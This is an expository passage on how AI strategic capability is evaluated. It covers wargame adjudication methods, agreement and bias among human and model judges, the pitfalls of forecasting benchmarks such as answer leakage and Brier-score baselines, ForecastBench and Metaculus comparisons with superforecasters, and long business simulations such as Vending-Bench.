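CSIAC's *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* sorts methods partly by how much the umpires decide and how much the rules do. In rigid adjudication, the rules decide everything. A table may give the odds that a convoy gets past a given number of submarines, but if it has no row for insurance, an offer of insurance has no effect. All umpires will give the same ruling, but players can't benefit from an idea that the game's designers didn't have.

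In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a first result and the umpire can change it. For example, the result from a table might be that two shipping companies in ten keep sailing under such a blockade. The umpire might raise this to five because insurance removes one of their main reasons to stop. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) describes a programme at the US Naval War College that uses this method, with tables based on real operations, exercises and intelligence assessments.

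In free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgment. A former shipping manager might rule that the companies will sail, while a retired admiral might rule that their crews will refuse. A speaker at the forum that Burns and colleagues document pointed out that such umpires still apply rules, but rules drawn from their own experience, which varies widely. Umpires also have little time. In one large game, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and a schedule of two moves a day leaves about two hours for adjudication.

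In a matrix game, the players argue about what would happen. The ally's player says that companies stay away mainly because they fear losing a ship, and an opponent replies that insurance doesn't protect the crew. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) describes a version by the wargame designer Tom Mouat in which everyone then estimates the odds independently and all reveal their estimates at once. If five people say 20%, 40%, 55%, 60% and 70%, the game uses the median, 55%, and a die roll decides the outcome. The players seriously consider the unusual move this way, but the result depends partly on how well its player argues, and language models can produce plausible arguments for almost anything.

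None of these methods can show whether the offer would work against a real blockade. Participants in the Naval War College forum agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes, not predictions. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, warns that the usual methods become unreliable on novel problems, for which umpires have little experience or data. This is a problem for a test of strategic capability, because the moves that would reveal an original strategist are the ones umpires have the least basis for judging.

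### How far human judges agree

Suppose two judges mark 100 plans as sound or unsound and agree on 80 of them. If both had tossed coins, they would have agreed on about 50. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge approves a plan. If both approve 10% of plans, they will agree on 82% by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9), so a raw agreement of 85% gives a kappa of only 0.17.

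There seem to be no published figures on how often human umpires agree about the same open-ended strategic moves. The nearest evidence, from related tasks, suggests that people agree much more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), two people answering yes-or-no questions about AI-written research plans agreed on 88.4% of the answers (kappa 0.77). When three experts scored AI-produced economic research for *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research* (2025), their scores correlated at only 0.38. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), the average correlation between pairs of 16 experts was 0.158.

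The military studies found similar problems. For *A Behaviorally Anchored Assessment Tool to Measure Tactical Thinking Proficiency* (2005), Phillips, Shafer and colleagues had five researchers rate how officers reasoned about tactical problems. Their first-round ratings correlated at 0.32 on average. Phillips and colleagues then refined the scale, aiming for 80% agreement, but published before confirming its final reliability.

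In *A Validation Methodology for Human Behavior Representation Models* (2004), Goerger, Darken and McGinnis showed 182 infantry officers the same simulated soldiers fighting in a town. Their ratings were inconsistent on 50 of 159 items, and 53% of the officers showed at least one of four biases, such as sticking to a first impression. Ratings also depended on how many grades the officers could choose from. On a scale from 0 to 1, groups that could only pass or fail the soldiers' overall performance gave it an average of 0.82 or more, while groups with five or seven grades gave it between 0.48 and 0.67. The officers were judging basic infantry tasks, for which the army has written standards, so agreement on strategy could well be worse.

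Biggs and Anderson (2025) note in *Using Tactical Decision Games as a Cognitive Assessment and Development Tool* that experts may disagree about the best course of action, and that such tests may be better at finding consensus on what not to do. A panel may therefore reliably identify blunders but be unable to say which of two decent plans is better.

### Language models as umpires

A language model can read thousands of free-text moves, which makes it an attractive umpire. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) presented the first version of Snow Globe, in which models can act as both the players and the umpire. The players write their plans without seeing each other's, and the umpire turns them into a story of what happens next. To get events that no player had planned, such as riots, Hogan and Brennen told the umpire to include unexpected consequences.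 At its worst, the umpire repeated itself or invented plans that the players hadn't made.

They simulated a crisis between two invented countries 20 times for each pair of leaders. Armed conflict broke out once when both leaders had instructions to avoid war at all costs, four times when only one did, and 14 times when both were willing to start a war. The leaders' instructions mattered, unlike in the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, where pacifists and sociopaths made much the same choices. But the umpire's task was to write a coherent story, not to work out which plan would succeed, so a player could do well just by writing a plan that reads well.

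Epstein tested how much the adjudication method matters when the umpire is a model, using 378 actions from nine games of an exercise about AI agents that had broken into a company's servers. The players followed a script and stated the odds that each action would succeed, with reasons for and against. The umpire then set a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed and changed only the umpire.

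In one case, the player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled freely, it set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the same action failed.

Epstein also ran the same judges a second time on the same actions. The table shows how many outcomes changed.

| Judge | Adjusting the rulebook's ruling (semi-rigid) | Ruling freely |
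| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Replacing one model with the other changed outcomes only about 3 percentage points more often than rerunning the same model did, and nine games are too few to confirm even that difference. Epstein concludes that evaluators should choose the method before choosing the judge.

That advice is sensible if the aim is stability, although a judge that starts from the rulebook's number was always likely to vary less. Stable rulings can still be inaccurate. The rulebook gives the same ruling every time, but it does so by using the player's own odds without checking them. No human umpires ruled on the same actions, so the experiment can't show which rulings were better. Epstein, who runs a consultancy that could profit from wider use of these methods, has not yet tested whether the result holds for ordinary grading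 of AI work.

The experiment also showed that the overall success rate can barely change even when judges disagree on many individual outcomes. A panel of four models reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, 24 in the player's favour and 16 against, so the number of successes rose by only 8. A test that compares players would have produced different winners at about the same average score. Conclusions based on few rulings are especially fragile. One of the exercise's findings depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games supporting it changed in every rerun.

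The judges gave no useful warning of this. No panel member reported being unsure in any of the 1,511 individual rulings, and how far the members disagreed had almost no correlation (0.02) with whether the panel overturned the rulebook.

### The biases of model judges

Epstein cites research from 2023 and 2024 which found that a model judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two answers it compares, and that model judges tend to favour long answers and their own answers. There seem to be no recent figures on how much order and length affect verdicts on strategic play.

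Newer figures on favouritism are small and mixed. Zhu and colleagues had eight models rate the reputation of negotiators in their benchmark on a 100-point scale. The GPT and Gemini judges scored their own families about one point higher, while the Claude judges were harsher on theirs. When counting lies, the GPT judges were harsher on their own family, while the Grok and Claude judges were more lenient on theirs. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared a model judge with people who didn't know which model had helped with each text. The judge scored GPT texts 0.33 points higher than the people did, and Claude texts 0.15 points higher. The difference between these two gaps could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

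Leniency looks like a bigger problem. In *Agentic Workflows for Economic Research*, two model judges gave an average score of 0.645 to work that experts scored at 0.440. All the judges in *Idea2Plan* wrongly approved items more often than they wrongly rejected them. A judge that is equally lenient with everyone will still rank players correctly, but it will pass too many of them if humans set the pass mark.

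Like human experts, model judges seem to agree more about bad work than about good work. In *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)* (2026), four judges all ranked Llama 3.3 70B last, but the order of the three leading models depended on the judge.

In some studies, a model appears to judge better than an expert partly because the model is compared with the experts' average, while the experts are compared with each other. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual ratings, as *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026) points out in a similar case. In the study of managerial decisions, the model's scores correlated at 0.715 with the experts' average, while pairs of experts correlated at 0.158. If all pairs of experts agree about equally well, a single expert should correlate at about 0.34 with the average of the other 15. The model still did better than that, but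 by a smaller margin.

Averaging evaluations helps AI models too. In *Generative artificial intelligence and evaluating strategic decisions*, Doshi, Bell and colleagues (2025) had AI models and experts rank 60 business models in each study. The AI models' individual evaluations were often inconsistent and biased, but their combined rankings tended to resemble the experts'.

### Whether expert approval tracks good outcomes

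A judge that resembles experts is only as useful as the experts' judgment. Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right, because they can share a mistake. Epstein reports a question about Australian clinical policy that eight AI systems all got wrong. An AI auditor then checked the answer key and agreed with the eight systems rather than the official source.

Disagreement between judges sets a minimum for their average error rate. If every plan either works or fails and two judges disagree about 20% of plans, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average error rate is at least 10%.

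Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is the best-known test of how accurately experts predict. Over nearly two decades, Tetlock collected some 28,000 predictions from 284 people whose job was to comment or advise on politics and economics. Their predictions were little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple rules that extend recent trends. They predicted about as well outside their own field as within it, and the experts most in demand with the media did worse than the others.

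Approving a plan involves predicting its effects. A judge who likes the insurance offer, for example, expects the companies to sail. Tetlock's results are therefore a reason to doubt that experts' approval predicts good outcomes. The evidence is indirect, because Tetlock asked experts to predict events, often years ahead, rather than to judge plans. An expert who can't predict an election may still notice that a convoy will run out of fuel. Some people, called superforecasters, predict much better than others, so researchers could choose judges by their forecasting record instead of their rank.

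### A workable protocol

Suppose researchers collect 40 plans from experienced officers and 40 from models, all written from the same briefing on the blockade and within the same word limit. An editor puts the plans into one format and removes clues to who wrote them. The judges read them in random order, rate them, and then guess which ones a model wrote. If they guess right much more than half the time, the blinding has failed. Blinding matters because the label alone can change how people respond, as in the bargaining experiment where players labelled AI earned 18% less.

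The researchers should set the criteria before anyone reads a plan and, as Goerger and colleagues recommend, describe what earns each score. The criteria must not assume a particular solution. For example, "anticipates the enemy's likely response" can apply to any plan, but "assigns warships to each convoy" would penalise the insurance offer for being original.

The number of judges depends on how well they agree. If the ratings of any two judges correlate at r, the average of k judges has a reliability of

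kr / (1 + (k − 1)r),

which is the correlation to expect with the average of another panel of the same kind. With the 0.38 from the economics study, three judges reach 0.65 and six reach 0.79.

Model judges can supplement human judges, but they should come from several developers, rate everything twice and see each pair of plans in both orders. Researchers should also check them against people, as Zhu and colleagues did with two human annotators, whose own ratings correlated at 0.64 for lies and 0.76 for reputation. Researchers can also mix human and model plans to test whether the model judges are more generous than people to all plans, which is leniency, or only to plans written by models, which is bias.

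All judges should submit their scores and reasons before any discussion, and the researchers should publish the individual scores. If three judges give the insurance offer 9, 8 and 1, publishing only the average of 6 would hide that the third judge may have seen a fatal flaw. Epstein proposes that evaluators also publish how often a judge changes its ruling on a second run and how many rulings each conclusion is based on.

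Even with all these precautions, the ratings can't show that the best-rated plan would work. The judges rate it before the enemy has responded, and much of strategy is dealing with that response. Playing several more rounds would let the enemy respond, but an umpire would then have to decide what each response achieved. And if a government tried the insurance offer and the ships sailed, nobody would know whether warships would have done better.

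## Forecasting real events

Forecasts can be scored against what happens, so nobody has to judge how good they were. If an analyst gives a 70% chance that a blockade will end by June, everyone can see in June whether it did. Forecasting tests therefore avoid the disagreements between umpires that occur in open-ended wargames. Many of the events being forecast also depend on what governments, firms or voters decide, so the tests are relevant to at least the part of strategic capability that consists of understanding other actors.

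### Scoring a probability

Most forecasting tests use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Evaluators average it over all questions, and lower is better. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) gives the example of two models that both predict the same event but with very different confidence, one at a probability of 0.55 and the other at 0.95.

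| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.55 | (0.55 − 1)² = 0.2025 | (0.55 − 0)² = 0.3025 |
| 0.95 | (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025 | (0.95 − 0)² = 0.9025 |

The bold forecast gains 0.20 if it is right and loses 0.60 if it is wrong, so it pays only for someone who is fairly sure. More generally, suppose a forecaster believes that the chance is q but reports p. The expected score is

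q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% and reports it has an expected score of 0.21. Reporting 50% would raise the expected score to 0.25, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30.

Reporting honest probabilities gives a forecaster the best expected score, but not always the best chance of coming first. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that many questions can depend on one event, such as an election. Suppose 20 questions will all resolve as yes if one candidate wins and as no otherwise, and the race is even. An honest forecaster answers 50% to every question and scores 0.25. A gambler who answers 90% to every question has an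 even chance of scoring 0.01 or 0.81. The gambler's average score is much worse, at 0.41, but the gambler has a 50% chance of topping the leaderboard.

A Brier score also means little without a baseline. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, and if most events don't happen, always forecasting the usual frequency does better than that. Li, Li and Cong gave 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket to six models that could not search the web. On recent questions, the four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, only modestly better than the 0.216 a constant forecast would have scored.

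### Why past events make poor questions

Epoch AI, a research group, argues in favour of tests that ask only about the future because no model can have memorised an outcome that doesn't exist yet. But developers then have to wait weeks or months for a score, so many of them use backtests instead. In a backtest, a system gets only information from before some past date and predicts events that have since happened. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways the answers can leak.

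Forecasting questions about past events can reveal their own answers. For example, a test given in 2025 might include a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model given the test date can infer that the answer is no, because a yes could not have been graded yet. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% of those in another had shortcuts of this kind. Questions that researchers write from old news articles have a related fault. They can include details that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand, such as whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit.

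Search engines also leak information about later events, even when results are limited to earlier dates. Paleka and colleagues found a page dated January 2024 that mentioned a Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Even correctly dated pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently returned the city's virology institute, which few people elsewhere had heard of then.

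Nor is a model's stated training cutoff a guarantee. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 denied knowing of any meeting between the American and Chinese presidents that year. When the prompt put its cutoff at November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. (It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed a November visit.)

Leaks like these can decide whether a system seems to match human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of such claims, describes a system that scored 0.0934 on 177 past questions, against 0.0952 for a human crowd (lower is better). The system was ahead only after its developers rescaled its probabilities, which they did not do for the crowd. Misdated search results may also have given it some of the answers.

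The best measurement of the problem is *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (July 2026), in which Douven asked 15 models to forecast events on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. Ten were commercial cloud models and five were small models that run on an ordinary computer. None could search. Douven averaged the forecasts within each group, first on the original 208 questions and then on 94 "clean" ones, which resolved after every model's training cutoff.

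| | Original questions | Clean questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brier score of the cloud models | 0.254 | 0.312 |
| Brier score of the small models | 0.345 | 0.340 |
| How much worse the small models did | 35.8% | 8.9% |

The gap shrank because the cloud models did worse, while the small ones barely changed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from second place to ninth. The clean set included 46 extra questions, but the gap still shrank, to 13.4%, when Douven left these out and used only the 48 clean questions from the original set.

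Douven attributes the change to contamination. Staleness may explain part of it, because a model knows more about the background to events soon after its cutoff, and this legitimate advantage fades with time. The clean scores are also worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always forecasting 50%. The 8.9% gap is therefore between two groups that showed no skill on these questions, and it is weak evidence of how such models compare when they can read the news.

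*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, by Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), shows how much work it takes to keep later information out of a backtest. Its 287 questions all start from 1 July 2026, after the training cutoffs of the eight models that could search. These models searched the live web and an archive of pages captured before that date. A separate model checked each page from the live web for later information, without seeing the question or the answer, and withheld 16% of about 300,000 pages. The archive alone, which can't contain later news, produced about four fifths of the improvement from searching, so leaks can't explain most of it.

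Even so, the best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored only about 0.17, and on a quarter of the questions the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%. Some errors would be familiar to a human analyst. For example, several models relied on a launch date circulating on social media instead of a newer official statement.

### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses only questions about future events, with 500 in each round. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from sources such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, about events that people are already forecasting on four public platforms.

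ForecastBench's human standard is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, chosen for their accurate records, who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Today's AI systems answer different questions, so ForecastBench adjusts scores for difficulty. For dataset questions, it estimates difficulty from how well forecasters in general did on each one. For market questions, it subtracts the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecast was due. According to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an analysis posted on a forecasting forum, the superforecasters scored 0.0830 on the 57 market questions that have resolved and the market scored 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173.

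ForecastBench then converts the result into a Brier Index,

100 × (1 − √Brier score),

in which always saying 50% earns 50 and perfect foresight earns 100. Before converting an adjusted market score, it adds the average difficulty of all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. This gives the superforecasters 100 × (1 − √(0.0769 − 0.0173)), or 75.6.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In tests of the hypothesis that a system and the superforecasters are equally accurate, the p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, 0.16 and 0.15 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

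As with GPT-5 and the business students, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove equality. The comparison on market questions uses 57 human answers, and the 95% interval for the superforecasters' adjusted score runs from −0.0354 to −0.0016. With an interval that wide, a real difference could easily go undetected. To demonstrate parity, the institute would have to decide in advance what gap is small enough to ignore, and then show that the true gap is smaller.

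The institute cautions that the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation from 2024 that grows less reliable with time, that the intervals overlap substantially, and that results may shift as more questions resolve. It announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but seems to have published no results from it by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, responded within days. It has a commercial interest in the outcome, but most of its objections can be checked. *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with human forecasts from 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. Experiments have found that teams forecast better than individuals.

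Another feature of the design favours the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* objected that the benchmark compared one model with a crowd's median forecast, which is usually more accurate than the forecasts of individual members. This matters less for Cassi's system, which combines several models. Only a new round could settle which side benefits more overall.

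Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgment about unusual events. Two of the institute's examples are whether Messi will outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment would prefer questions from people who have decisions to make.

Its evidence that superforecasters still have an edge is thinner. It describes a test by the *Financial Times* on American interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. It reports that superforecasters had put the chance of a cut in September 2025 at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The cut came, but a forecast of 92% would have received a penalty of only 0.08², or 0.0064. If the central bank had not cut, the superforecasters would have got the worst possible score.

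Index values from different dates are not comparable, because the conversion to the index depends on an average difficulty that changes over time. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters' index on market questions as 80.3, against 75.8 for the best AI system. By August, the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6 because the average difficulty had risen, although none of their forecasts had changed. The conversion doesn't affect who is ahead on a given day, and in August Cassi's system was ahead of the superforecasters by a point.

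### What a copied price would score

Human and AI forecasters on ForecastBench see the market's price when they answer a market question. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen. A good forecaster will often agree with a good market, so this doesn't prove that the model copied the prices, but it raises the question of how much forecasters add to the market price.

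Dominus answered it by calculating what someone would score by handing the price back unchanged. The price that forecasters see is ten days old on the day their answer is due. Over some 3,000 questions, it had a Brier score 0.0076 worse than the price on the due date. A copier's index is therefore

100 × (1 − √(0.0769 + 0.0076)) = 70.9.

In August 2026, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than that. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above it, and Cassi's system scored 5.7 points above it.

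ForecastBench also tested its own basic models with and without the market price in the prompt. Without the price, they scored 51.5, hardly better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored 68.1, still less than they would have scored by copying the price. A reader who saw only the 68.1 might credit the models with forecasting skill, even though almost all of their advantage over always answering 50% came from being given the price.

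Dominus then tested 527 sets of forecasts one by one, and 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because some of the hundreds of entries will beat the market by luck. Without the correction, Cassi's system (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) did significantly better than the market.

The post overstates how many forecasters did worse than the price they were shown when it puts the number at 442. Its calculation uses the adjusted scores, which compare forecasters with the newer price from the due date. Someone who copied the older price they were shown would also score slightly worse than the newer one. The institute uses the newer price because entrants with search tools can look it up.

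Dominus reports the two exceptions without correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose for their earlier record, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which attracted attention by doing well on this same leaderboard.

About half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, which leaves little room to improve on the market. Wang and colleagues blocked prediction-market sites to test whether models could match a liquid market without seeing its price, which takes skill. On 54 questions that Polymarket also covered, six of their eight models scored between 1.8 index points below the market and 2.7 above it, though the models may still have seen the odds quoted in news articles. The sample is small, but the result suggests that current models can work out roughly what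 traders know.

### Bots against professionals

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares AI systems with people on the same questions at the same time, so the human baseline is not out of date. It hides the people's forecasts from the bots so that they cannot copy them. In the spring 2026 tournament, which ran from January to April, ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the questions the bots answered. Metaculus formed a team of the ten best bots based on their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each side's forecasts, mostly by taking the median.

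The head-to-head score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question, it is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability).

At a score of −20, the bots gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and at −1.25 about 1% less. The table combines the spring analysis with newer results from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December.

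| Tournament | Bot team's score | Did the professionals win significantly? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In July 2026, Good Judgment wrote that the professionals had led every tournament "by a large margin". Metaculus published the spring results on 2 September, in Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026), and they made that argument out of date. The summer result (p = 0.935) is as close to a tie as such a tournament is likely to produce, although the p-value implies a margin of error of about six points either way.

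Individual professionals still look stronger than individual bots. Nine of the ten beat every bot in the spring, and four did in the summer. Averaging several bots' forecasts seems to remove some of their errors. In the spring, the best single bot scored −4.5 against the professionals, while teams of two to ten bots scored about −2. The individual ranking adds up points across questions, so it penalises bots that skip some. The bot Preseen-Chestnut answered only 71 of the 99 questions and came 15th, although its average score per question was the fifth highest.

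These are results for whole systems, and the scaffold matters more than it used to. Metaculus enters its own simple bots that use one fixed prompt, and the best of them came second in spring 2025. A year later, the best of these bots, built on GPT-5.1, came 18th, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. Some of that drop may be due to the model, because most successful competitors reported using newer ones.

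Results from open contests between people and bots are consistent with this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup and a bot came third. On 20 August, a bot led the summer Cup, and bots held five of the top ten places. With about fifty questions per Cup, luck plays a large part. The forecaster Robert de Neufville, who doubted a year earlier that language models could compete with the best people, writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they are now close. He works with Preseen, a company that builds such bots.

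It is unclear how much better AI systems can get at forecasting. Astral Codex Ten quotes a prediction by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error is due to chance. If they are right, the best systems will all score just below the same limit, and forecasting scores will no longer be useful for telling them apart.

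### Accurate forecasts and good decisions

To predict whether a government will call an early election, a forecaster has to understand what it wants, what it fears and what its rivals might do. A strategist needs the same understanding, so a good record on such questions is evidence for part of strategic capability. But many forecasting questions require little of it, such as a Metaculus question about how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. An overall score mixes both kinds, so evaluators who care about strategy should report separately on questions that depend on someone's decision. Scores on those questions might be lower. In the backtest by Wang and colleagues, searching for information improved forecasts in most fields but helped little or even made them worse in geopolitics, perhaps because much of the coverage consists of competing predictions.

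Forecasting also doesn't test how well a system chooses an action. A tenant's adviser may correctly estimate a 40% chance of a rent cut without knowing what the tenant should offer in return. In TERMS-Bench, the model with the most accurate beliefs about the other side was far from the best bargainer.

In a forecasting tournament, the forecasts don't affect the event. A central bank doesn't change its decision because a bot on Metaculus expects a rate cut, and it has no reason to mislead the bot. But a supplier who knows that a buyer's agent predicts prices from the tone of emails can write gloomier emails to mislead the agent. A Brier score from a tournament doesn't measure whether a system would notice such manipulation.

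A good average score may not be enough for someone who acts on a forecast. An insurer who charges for a 1% risk when the true risk is 5% will lose a lot of money, yet the error adds only 0.0016 (0.04²) to the expected Brier score. It helps to also check calibration, or whether events given a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time. Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored within one index point of GPT-6 Astra, but its probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 6 for GPT-6 Astra.

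### Forecasts that depend on an action

A conditional forecast is closer to decision-making because it gives the probability of an event if someone takes a particular action. A café owner could ask how likely a rival is to cut prices if the café cuts its own, and if it doesn't. In a hypothetical example from Astral Codex Ten, political consultants ask for a candidate's chances with and without a certain advertisement.

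A forecast of what will happen if someone takes an action can be accurate without showing the action's effect, because people's reasons for acting may also predict the outcome. Suppose the rival plans a price cut in half of all months and carries out its plan whatever the café does. The café's owner often hears about the plan, and cuts prices in 80% of the months when there is one and in 20% of the others. The rival will then cut prices in 80% of the months when the café does and in 20% of the months when it doesn't. A forecaster who gives those probabilities is accurate and will get a good Brier score. But an owner who concludes that cutting prices provokes the rival is wrong, because the café's cuts have no effect on the rival's.

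Astral Codex Ten argues that prediction markets can't avoid this problem, since no rule for settling the bets can express the causal claim people usually have in mind. One can ask an AI system for the causal claim directly, but nobody can grade the answer, because only one of the two actions takes place.

Randomisation would make such answers gradable. If the café tossed a coin each month to decide whether to cut prices, its decision would not depend on the rival's plans. The right forecast would be 50% either way, and a system that forecast 80% and 20% would lose points. Evaluators could also randomise moves in negotiation tests. Before each offer, the model would forecast the other side's answer to two possible offers, and the software would pick one at random and send it. Over many rounds, the Brier score would measure how well the model predicts the consequences of its own moves. In Payne's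 nuclear crisis game, the models also predicted their opponent's next action every turn, but they chose their own actions freely, so the game doesn't isolate this skill.

### Forecasts during a war

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, tested models in conditions closer to those in which strategists work. They studied the first days of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, after the models' training cutoffs. They picked 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March and wrote 42 questions with checkable answers, such as whether Iran would try to disrupt shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. At each moment, the models received news articles published by then and gave their reasoning and a probability.

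On the eve of the war, the models mostly gave more weight to the size of the American deployment than to official statements, and reasoned that Washington would lose credibility if it withdrew without major concessions. They were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on political questions involving many actors. Some were also inconsistent. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash treated American strikes as imminent in one answer, then gave considerable weight to diplomacy in the next, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent. A strategist who relies on both answers will plan badly, and separate Brier scores for each question would not reveal the inconsistency.

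Li, Li and Zhou say their study is not a benchmark. Their conclusions come mainly from reading the answers. Some outcomes were still open at the time of writing, at least a week later, and they counted events that had not yet occurred as not having happened.

Even this design may not have kept out later news. One answer quoted from the moment of Iran's first strikes, on 28 February, already discusses Mojtaba Khamenei's appointment as supreme leader, which the paper's timeline puts on 3 March. The answer may come from a later moment, or a news site may have updated an article without changing its date, a problem Paleka and colleagues warn about.

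The models' answers also had no effect on the war. During the next crisis, researchers could ask the models what one government should do and how the other side would respond, but they could check the predicted response only if the government happened to take the recommended action.

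## Long simulations of firms, markets and civilisations

In a long simulation, unlike a forecasting test, a model's own decisions change what happens next. A model running a simulated shop may spend most of its cash on slow-selling drinks in the first week and then be unable to afford the snacks customers want in the second. If it pays a little too much for every can, it has less to reinvest after each order. A good plan to undercut the shop next door stops working once that shop cuts its prices too.

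### How errors add up

The leading models finish Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending-machine business, with a large profit. A slide on the conference site AI Engineer (2026) puts the simulation at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other agent benchmarks it lists. If a single mistake ruined the task, an agent that got each step right 99% of the time would have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of getting through 100 steps. Its chance of getting through 2,000 would be about one in 500 million.

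The 37% figure is too low because agents can recover from mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps without lasting damage rises to 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Mistakes also differ in cost. A mistyped order wastes a few dollars, but a long contract with a dishonest supplier can bankrupt the business.

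Opponents make it harder for an agent to recover from mistakes. In a long solo task, such as fixing a large program, the program doesn't get worse while the agent corrects a mistake, but in a market a competitor can use that time to win over customers. The evaluation organisation METR rates models by how long a person would need for the tasks they can complete. Those ratings measure whether an agent can keep working towards a goal, but not whether it can do so while someone tries to stop it.

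### A year with a vending machine

In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs tested whether agents stay coherent over long periods. They chose a business in which every step is simple, so that failures would come mainly from the length of the task. The models often performed worse as the simulation went on.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is harder. It gives an agent $500 to run a vending machine for one simulated year. The agent searches for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine, sets prices and pays $2 a day for the location. Some suppliers overcharge or use bait-and-switch tactics, deliveries arrive late, trusted suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs.

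Scores have risen quickly. Grok 4.3 finished with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon led in mid-November with $16,484, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with $15,515. Andon Labs once estimated, by calculation rather than by having a person play, that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so the best model earns about a quarter of that.

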